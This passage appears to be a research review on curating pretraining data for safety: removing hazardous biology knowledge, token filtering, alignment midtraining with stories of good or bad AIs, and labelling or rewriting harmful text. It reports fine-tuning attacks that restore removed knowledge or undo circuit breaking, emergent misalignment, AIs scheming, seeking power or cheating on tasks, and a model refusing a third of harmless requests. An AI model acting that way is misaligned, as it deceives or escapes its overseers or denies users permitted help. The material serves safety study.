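Studies of dangerous knowledge remove a subject from the training data rather than a style of behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that might help someone do serious harm. They tested for this knowledge safely with a public set of about 1,200 questions on background knowledge that is harmless in itself.

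The filter starts with a list of about 6,000 specialist terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus. The filter flags the rest, and its stricter version removes them all. In the milder version, a trained classifier rechecks the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training, which reduces the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

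The filtered models scored at about chance on a version of the test that doesn't show the answer options. Their general abilities hardly changed, though EleutherAI, which led the work, reports slight losses on MMLU with the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The group had expected more damage from discarding nearly a tenth of the documents, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

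A filter can look good on such a test and still offer little protection if someone can easily put the knowledge back. This is a particular concern for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over 10,000 steps. The models' test scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

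For comparison, they tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal numbers when the forbidden topic comes up. A short period of training on the papers undid it. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid it, while the filtered models were unaffected. Circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, so damaging the hiding mechanism is enough to bring it back.

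When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered almost as well as the unfiltered one. A chatbot with a search engine could thus find much of what its training left out. Circuit breaking helped when the answer was in the prompt, so it complements filtering. But no combination of methods held up when a model was both trained further and given such a passage.

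The same weakness could be useful to a company that runs its own model. EleutherAI suggests that such a company could train a model without the sensitive material and give trusted users, such as vetted biologists, access to a database that contains it.

### A third of a small margin

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with filtering and one without, on equal numbers of documents. They report that filtering reduced performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%.

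That figure is a share of the model's lead over guessing. Accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the lead shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop is well outside the 0.4-point margin of error, but even the unfiltered model did little better than chance. General knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss, and the mathematics results were noisy.

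The classifier that best distinguished harmful from harmless documents was a large model following written instructions, but the researchers had tested it on documents written by a language model. When they added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the trained model's score for harmful knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents were too different from the artificial ones. For the final experiment, they used only the smaller classifier, which they had trained on labelled examples.

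Chen and colleagues didn't test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge. Their experiment is good evidence that a filter can reduce a model's knowledge in the developer's own training setup, but it doesn't show how long the reduction would last if someone else trained the model further.

### Words instead of documents

An article about growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella in one sentence. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep that sentence or remove the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

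They trained a small classifier to identify medical tokens using the words on both sides, since "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. They then tried two ways of using its labels. The first keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The second replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never receives them.

For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than removing documents did. Token removal also became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but lost only slightly in biology and not noticeably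 in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. Their refusal results seem at first to contradict Li and colleagues. The model trained with blanks declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without declining noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions. If a model had to know a subject to refuse questions about it, both of these models should have done badly, because both lacked medical knowledge.

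Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to detect unfamiliar words. It had rarely been trained on medical terms, so it could use unfamiliarity as the signal to refuse. Consistent with this, filtered models were almost as good as unfiltered ones at separating medical from other text, but had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Such a model can refuse a whole subject, but would have trouble refusing one branch of medicine while discussing another.

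### How quickly the knowledge comes back

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that filtered knowledge can return much faster than *Deep Ignorance* suggests. They also used medicine as the test subject, and removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters then matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers after training on only 100,000 tokens of them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had still not caught up after 300 million tokens.

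The models differed in size and subject, but I suspect the measure matters most. Predicting a medical paper depends partly on its vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and may have seen few research papers. An exam question usually requires a particular fact, which can take a model much longer to learn. The exam is probably the better measure for someone worried about misuse, though neither measure shows whether a model could help with a real project.

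Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to slow the recovery. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. This did some further damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. But that is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and a determined attacker could easily do that much training.

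An attacker may find suitable text harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test they used and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and that truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. Filtering therefore offers more protection against someone with a few downloaded papers than against a well-funded laboratory.

It is uncertain how well filtering will work in the largest models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but their models were all small, and they warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether models can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

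### Facts and conduct

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering should work better for dangerous biology than for toxicity because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily reconstruct it. Abuse doesn't require such specialized knowledge, so a model that has learned the names of ethnic groups, contemptuous words and the grammar of insults can combine them without having been trained on any racist posts.

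A model that doesn't recognize a dangerous biology question may still be safe, because it doesn't know the dangerous answer. But a model can still write an insult that it can't tell from a joke. Rathi and Radford's model apparently treated unfamiliar words as a warning, which wouldn't work for most insults because their words appear all over the corpus in other contexts.

Two other findings fit this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it targets broad areas of knowledge rather than narrower behaviours.

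The explanation is still a conjecture, since the studies used different models, corpora and tests. Researchers could test it directly by removing abuse from one copy of a corpus and a technical subject from another, training a model on each, and then giving both models the same post-training and attacks. They could also vary how much abuse they keep, which would help show whether the total amount or the share of the corpus matters.

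If the conjecture is right, developers can remove a narrow technical subject from a corpus and still keep the full range of human conduct, but removing all abusive text might leave post-training with less material to work with. That favours keeping some, though not all, of the abusive text. Tice and colleagues, whose experiments concern text about AI, suggest combining several methods and filtering out especially harmful examples.

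Some harms involve both knowledge and conduct. A model could learn most of what it needs to write a fraudulent email from ordinary advertising, which is full of flattery and false urgency, so removing every known scam from the corpus would probably not stop it from writing one. Breaking into a bank's computers takes technical knowledge that is much less common in ordinary text, so filtering is more likely to prevent that.

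## What the corpus says about AI systems

A representative corpus includes a great deal of writing about AI going wrong. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of the crew. The machines in the *Terminator* films try to exterminate humanity. AI safety researchers have published at length on how a system might deceive its developers. Developers later tell the finished model that it is an AI, so these texts could affect its conduct more than the same amount of text about other wrongdoers, such as pirates.

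### Self-fulfilling misalignment

In a 2025 essay, *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner set out the hypothesis that a model trained on descriptions of AIs misbehaving learns to predict misbehaviour from AIs. The model would then misbehave when a prompt casts it as an AI.

Two other essays, both by pseudonymous writers, help explain why this might happen. In *Simulators* (2022), janus described a base model as a simulator that can produce any number of characters without being any of them. In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist pointed out that the helpful assistant is an invented character too. Its inventors gave few details about it, so a model has to fill in the rest from other text, including science fiction. Tice and colleagues name all three writers as influences on their experiment.

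A description can affect a model's behaviour even when the model has no examples to copy. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model replied in German when told to reply as Pangolin, although its training data included no replies by Pangolin. Descriptions of AIs in general might affect models in the same way.

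Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in AI safety writing of a trivial goal that leads an AI to take over the world. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal, so the model almost certainly got it from text about AI. The example shows where a model gets its idea of a scheming AI, but it isn't evidence that the model schemes, because the prompt had already supplied a secret goal and the model only had to name one.

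### The persona selection model

The persona selection model makes the hypothesis more precise. In this model, post-training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If developers train a model to give a certain answer, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would give it.

In a result called emergent misalignment, researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A possible explanation is that someone who slips flaws into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code explicitly, the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. This is consistent with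 the explanation, because a helpful character would also comply with such a request.

The strictest version of the idea treats post-training as an application of Bayes' rule. For two possible characters, A and B, and an answer y to a prompt x,

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B).

Suppose a base model treats a well-behaved AI as nine times as likely as a malicious one. It is then trained on an example containing a hidden security flaw, which the well-behaved character would write 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. The odds fall from 9 to 0.18, making the malicious character about 5.6 times as likely as the well-behaved one. If the example is instead a recipe that both characters would write equally often, the odds stay at 9. Post-training therefore can't change the odds between characters that behave alike in all its examples, so those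 odds still depend on the corpus. Marks and colleagues think this strict account is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

They also cite two studies of models' internals. One found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The other found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

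That last finding suggests that text about AI is not the only text that influences the Assistant's behavior. Asked why humans crave sugar, one Claude model wrote about "our ancestors". Another, running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. If the Assistant resembles people this much, its conduct also depends on how the corpus portrays people.

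### Four versions of a corpus

Tice and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more tokens. These included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which made the models familiar with the format of the tests.

They compared four versions of the corpus:

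- The unfiltered version left text about AI at its existing share.
- The filtered version removed most of it. A list of terms flagged any document that named an AI company, a machine villain or a technical concept such as "large language models". It also flagged documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous".
- The misaligned version added documents about AIs that choose badly, equal to about 1% of the unfiltered corpus (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining).
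- The aligned version added the same amount of text about AIs that choose well.

The filter was deliberately broad and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which Tice and colleagues replaced by repeating other documents. The flagged midtraining text included a news report about the ethics of military AI and a podcast transcript in which the host advertised a course on networking.

Each of the test's 4,174 questions describes a dilemma for an AI and offers two actions, one of which would help an AI pursue almost any selfish goal. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents for each action, in forms such as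 news reports, lecture transcripts and film plots. In each document, an AI faces a similar dilemma, takes that action and explains why it rejected the other. The textbook questions had no matching documents.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices by the base models when a prompt told them they were an AI.

| Corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
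| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the unfiltered model (45%) and the model trained on misaligned documents (51%) were both close to chance. The rise between them is therefore weak evidence that stories about bad AIs do harm, especially as scores on the textbook questions did not rise. The drop after filtering is better evidence that they do.

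Some of that drop may come from a tendency to pick whichever option comes first. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency, but for most prompts the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If a fifth of a model's answers depended only on position, a true rate of 31% would be measured as about 35%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

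Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while adding misaligned documents raised them only to 51%. Suppose a model answers each question as either the ordinary corpus or the added documents would suggest, and that aligned documents always suggest the aligned choice and misaligned documents the misaligned one. To reach 9%, the model must follow the aligned documents four times in five. If it followed the misaligned documents equally often, it would make misaligned choices 89% of the time, so simple imitation can't explain both results. Other text, such as multiple-choice exercises that reward correct-looking answers, may have counteracted the misaligned documents, since one option in each question sounds respectable.

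### After post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations, including about 150,000 on safety, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained versions in which the added documents appeared only near the end, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The extra stage used 500 million tokens of the new documents and 500 million of repeated midtraining text.

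The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions. After post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Documents added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 34% |
| None, AI text filtered out | | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 1% | 9% |
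| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 74% | 43% |

After post-training, the aligned model still made far fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, both with the helpful-and-honest prompt (9% against 34%) and without it (13% against 35%). Post-training did not improve the aligned model and, without the prompt, made it slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly taught the models to refuse harmful requests from users and rarely concerned an AI that deceives its developers or seeks power.

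Surprisingly, the model that received misaligned documents throughout training made misaligned choices only 21% of the time after post-training, less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made bad conduct easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found when they added 4chan posts to a corpus. But the model had already improved sharply before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still receiving misaligned documents at the same rate. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their setup that would explain this.

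Misaligned documents that came late had the opposite effect and left the models worse than the unfiltered one, even after post-training. The result for early exposure comes from a single model, so it may be an accident of that run, and it isn't a good reason to add stories about treacherous AIs to a corpus.

Adding the aligned documents late also worked well. The version that received them in the extra stage used less than a tenth as many added tokens as the one that received them throughout, and both ended at 9%. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model without spending about $35,000 more to train one of this size from scratch. The finding also weakens the idea that good examples must be present from the start of pretraining to have a lasting effect.

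The gains look less impressive next to finished models from other developers. On the same questions, with the same prompt, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, two open models of similar size, made misaligned choices 8% and 13% of the time without training on any of these documents. Both are much more capable, and OLMo-3's developers used a fuller version of the same post-training. Good scores on this test evidently don't require special pretraining data, so the unfiltered model's 34% may be due as much to its weak training as to stories of evil machines.

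### The cost in ability

The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, the model trained with aligned documents throughout averaged 45%, and the two models with aligned documents added late averaged 47%.

Some scores changed more than the average. When the documents appeared throughout, the score on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, fell from 66% to 55%, and the score on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Inserting them late avoided most of the loss in science but lowered the score on MMLU's exam questions from 53% to 47%.

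Good conduct probably didn't cause most of this, since the model trained with misaligned documents throughout averaged 46%, and its PIQA score fell to 54%. Adding any large amount of artificial text might have a similar effect on a corpus carefully tuned for several of these tests. Reshuffling the training text may also have contributed.

### How closely the documents matched the test

The added documents were about the same dilemmas as the article questions, so the models had in effect read thousands of worked answers to each one. The textbook questions are the best evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised answers. No one had written documents for these questions, yet the aligned documents cut misaligned choices on them from 40% to 6%.

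The models may still have learned something narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both concern dangers such as deception and power-seeking. In the aligned option, the AI often reports something to its developers or stays within the limits they set. A model that learned to pick the most open and obedient option would do well on both sets, but it might not behave any better in a long task where nobody lists the options.

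The two options are also easy to tell apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when Tice and colleagues told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they asked it to choose as a misaligned AI would. They present this as proof that the questions are clear, as questions for testing small models need to be. It also means that any capable model can work out which answer the testers want, whatever it would do outside the test.

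Tice and colleagues' trials with fiction suggest that a close match matters a lot. They had public-domain books such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a cheerful, loyal AI companion, which produced 881 million tokens. A second collection had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both collections did much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas when added during midtraining, although the second helped somewhat when the prompt identified the model as that being.

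Stories that gave Huck Finn a loyal AI companion helped less than they should have if models simply absorb the character of the AIs they read about. Tice and colleagues offer another explanation. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, they say, so a model learns less about the AI from each page. They propose a fairer comparison, with stories and articles drawn from the same source material.

Personality tests also point to a narrow effect. In the base models, the aligned documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed broader traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Post-training removed most of the differences.

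The study had only one training run per condition because of the cost. Its error bars reflect eight ways of phrasing and ordering the questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9% that also appears with late insertion and with a filtered corpus, but it could easily explain the 6-point rise seen with the misaligned documents.

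### Bad advice undoes the effect

Tice and colleagues also tested whether a good start protects a model from emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned each of the four main models on one of three sets of harmless questions with subtly harmful answers: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They then asked the models unrelated questions and had another model judge the replies.

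All four models became broadly misaligned, and no version of the corpus consistently did better than the others. After training on bad financial advice, the model with the aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The persona selection model can explain this if the advice was strong enough evidence about the Assistant to outweigh everything in the corpus. The result is discouraging for developers who hoped that good examples in pretraining would protect a model against later mistakes.

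Harmless fine-tuning didn't undo the effect. The models stayed close to their earlier scores after another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. They showed no sign of the rebound towards pretraining that Ji and colleagues' theory predicts. The team reported such a rebound in an early draft of the study but withdrew the claim after a longer test.

A model may get better protection from documents about the meaning of a particular behaviour it is about to learn. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe work at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned in other ways. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in chat but not in longer tasks where they acted on their own. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used pretraining-style documents to break the link between cheating on a task and being a bad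 character.

### Larger models and longer post-training

The closest follow-up, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on as many misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

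On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all the models did well. The effect mostly faded in situations that were less like the documents:

- On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned documents did better on a test of blackmail, while the misaligned ones did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.
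- On all seven, both models scored at least as well as the one that had received neither kind of document.
- In tests where the model worked as an agent, including coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by drawing attention to alignment, regardless of what the AI in them chose. This explanation would fit Tice and colleagues' odd result for the model that received misaligned documents throughout, though neither experiment tested it. OpenAI also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that documents added earlier in training might have a more lasting effect.

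Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily post-training can override such documents in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and another described clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. The team trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on each set, using 190 million tokens per copy. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same crew.

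When the two rules later conflicted, the copy trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on profit picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents determined which rule each copy followed when the fine-tuning had left that open. The team then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter. After that, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

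According to the odds formula, each example that favours profit multiplies the odds against the charter, so 164 of them can outweigh almost any starting odds. Real post-training data comes from many sources and surely contains more than a few examples that conflict with the character a developer intends.

The documents did somewhat better at filling gaps in the examples. In another test, the fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The copy trained on charter documents followed the other two 53% of the time, versus 19% for a copy trained on unrelated text. The advantage shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing an AI following them. Reinforcement learning also reduced the advantage, to only 8 percentage points in a smaller model that answered without reasoning first.

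Baines and colleagues note that they used a simple invented setting, usually one run per condition, and methods that companies may have improved on in private. They also review more favourable results from other work. In one, Anthropic researchers found that documents about a model's written principles improved its conduct as an agent, and that the improvement could last through later reinforcement learning.

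### Causes other than stories

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks both phases of post-training affect a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. OpenAI's results fit that view, at least for documents like those Tice and colleagues used.

An AI might also become dangerous without learning from stories about dangerous AIs. An agent can usually achieve more of its goals, whatever they are, if it has more money and computing power and nobody can switch it off. A capable model could work this out from history or economics, or learn it by trial and error in reinforcement learning, even if its corpus never mentioned a rebellious robot. In that case, stories about good AIs might mainly suppress the clumsy early signs of trouble in weaker models, which developers would otherwise notice and study. Experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't settle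 this, because models of that size can't carry out plans to gain resources or avoid being switched off.

Stories about good AIs are also ambiguous, since an AI that is only pretending to be good behaves well until it sees its chance. By the odds formula, a story that fits both characters equally well doesn't change the odds between them. Longer stories could help if they include more chances to seize power. A pretender that passes up each safe opportunity 90% of the time would pass up 20 in a row only 12% of the time, so a story in which the AI passes up all 20 would multiply the odds that it is honest by about eight. But that story wouldn't be evidence against a pretender that waits until it is nearly certain to succeed.

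The influence of the corpus may grow as models become more capable. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger is concerned the problem may become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs. Writing about modern chatbots describes plenty of harmless ones, but most superhuman machines in fiction are dangerous.

### Natural proportions against curation

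Tice and colleagues found that leaving text about AI at its natural share produced more misaligned choices than removing it or adding good examples, both before and after post-training. This is an unwelcome result for a compiler who wants a faithful corpus. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Doing both lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 4%, but after post-training the rates were closer, at 9% and 7%.

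The unfiltered corpus came from DCLM, whose quality filter favours text that resembles simple explanations and chatbot answers, so it was not a pure sample of the web either. DCLM also draws on crawls from before 2023, so it contains very little about the assistants people now use every day. A crawl from 2026 has far more text about and by these assistants, and its natural proportions might produce a different result.

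Removal probably works less well because a model trained on almost nothing about AIs in difficult situations has to draw on other characters, and has no particular reason to expect an AI to let its developers correct it. Filtering also removes arguments about why certain conduct by an AI would be wrong. A model that later learned to exploit a flaw in its training tasks would then have less basis for judging what that implied. It would also be less useful for AI safety research.

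Even a faithful sample of what people write about AIs would be a poor record of how AIs behave. Reporting bias affects AIs as it does murderers, so routine successes, such as correctly converting a recipe to metric units, get little attention. In the experiment, added text equal to 1% of the corpus outweighed the natural record on the test questions, presumably because so little of that record concerned the same situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* extends the approach with text written for a particular character.

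Naturally occurring text contains hardly any examples of some of the behavior that developers want from AI systems. Marks and colleagues give the examples of an assistant that is comfortable with being switched off or modified, and one that can coordinate with many copies of itself. People are almost never in either position, and characters in novels who face being switched off usually resist. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to write characters who behave in the desired ways and add them to the training data.

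## Rewriting, labelling and adding text instead of removing it

A developer who wants a model to understand insults without using them can label them, rewrite them, or put disapproving comments next to them instead of deleting them from the corpus. These methods keep more of the range of human writing than a filter does, but they all add a judgement or a voice that the original writers didn't supply.

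### Labelling sentences good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried labelling on models with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, though later methods build on the idea. A scorer, such as a classifier for toxic comments, rates every sentence in the corpus. Software then puts one of two tags in front of each sentence, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. If GOOD and BAD stand for the tags, part of a forum post might become:

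> GOOD The shop opens at nine. BAD Only a moron would go there on a Saturday. GOOD You can park for free behind the church.

The model trains on the tagged text in the usual way. For sentences x₁ … xₙ with tags c₁ … cₙ, training pushes down

L = −log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ).

The model therefore learns what tends to follow each tag. The developer then prompts it with a GOOD tag, so it writes the kind of sentence that follows one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, adds that the researchers set the probability of both tags to zero while the model wrote ordinary prose. Otherwise it could have produced a BAD tag partway through and continued with the kind of sentence that follows that tag.

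Labelling cut the average toxicity score of the models' writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also tried deleting the worst documents, which worked nearly as well against toxicity. In their other two tasks, avoiding personal data and writing tidy Python code, deletion reduced general ability more than any other method did. Labelling reduced general ability only a little but made the writing slightly less varied.

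Labelling text from the start of training worked better than introducing feedback later. On the test for personal data, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), while models that trained normally and got feedback only in the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. None of the models was safe against a determined attacker, since an automated search for prompts that cause bad output kept getting worse text out of them for all ten rounds.

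The method's results depend on the scorer's accuracy. Suppose 10% of sentences are rude, and the scorer marks 80% of those as BAD, along with 5% of polite sentences. Rude sentences then make up 2/(2 + 85.5), or 2.3%, of those tagged GOOD, so even a model that learned to imitate the GOOD sentences perfectly would be rude 2.3% of the time.

Labelling keeps every text in the corpus, so it hardly affects the corpus's range. The model's output narrows later, when the developer asks it only for text labelled GOOD. If the scorer often mistakes a dialect for abuse, the model will still learn to understand that dialect but will seldom write it. A filter with the same bias would do more damage, because the model would have less chance to learn the dialect.

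### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with a large amount of new text. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, using both a language model and a smaller classifier and keeping the higher score. They then treated the harmful pages in several ways:

- For pages with scores of 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, with context about why the subject is sensitive. This produced 100 billion tokens.
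- For pages with scores of 4 or 5, a model wrote dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which the team called moral education.
- Software inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

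One of the original pages is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It describes the bodies of the three Black victims and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history and often connected to racism. The excerpt that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the place, the year and the souvenirs. A reader would find a clearer condemnation of lynching in the excerpt than in the caption, but would learn more about how ordinary people behaved from the detail about souvenirs.

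The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material and gave each the same safety training, after which nearly all attacks failed. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which undid much of the safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
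| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added as well | about 8% |

Training only on safe pages made the model slightly easier to attack, which fits the evidence from 4chan that a model benefits from exposure to abusive text. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures the attack success rate fell by 5.1 points at that step, compared with 8.5 for refusals and about 12 for tags. They added the steps in only one order, so each might have had a larger or smaller effect in a different position. Some of the gain from tags probably comes from the search procedure rather than the corpus. When the team introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

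Rewriting also seems to preserve facts. Sam and colleagues trained a model on the same material from the start, and it answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for a model trained only on safe pages. The new text may simply have been good training material, but pages about wars and crimes plausibly also contain a lot of general knowledge.

The method preserves subjects much better than it preserves the original writers' perspectives. A rewritten corpus still covers lynching, fraud and drug abuse, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote much of the text about them. The rewriting removes the people who defended lynching and the excuses they made. A model can learn from the new version that lynching was wrong, but it learns less about how people justified it to themselves, which it might need to know to recognise similar talk today.

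Some writers may have lost text that wasn't dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used the classifier that Maini and colleagues released and checked its ratings with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude gave the top score to only about 3% of the documents that the classifier had rated 5. Claude may have rated many of the others 3 or 4, and the check used a different corpus, but the classifier's ratings are evidently too high. The finished model was also overcautious, refusing 33.2% of harmless requests in the same paper's tests. Different post-training lowered this to 17.3% but let more attacks succeed.

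### Comments in the margin

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a way to add comments to web documents without replacing any of the original text. The researchers wrote a constitution, a set of principles for an assistant. They gave a language model the constitution and the opening part of a web document, and had it write a short first-person comment citing any articles of the constitution that applied. Software then inserted the comment where the opening part ended, after a marker showing that the speaker had changed. For example, the comment inserted in the middle of a page selling a miracle cure might be an objection that the page gives no evidence and could lead a sick person to stop taking real medicine.

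They added comments to every document that the classifier rated 3 or higher and to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the commenting voice wouldn't appear only next to harmful material. About one document in ten received comments. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Two had no comments, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. The other three received comments from the start, only in midtraining, or at both times. All five then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the voice of the comments.

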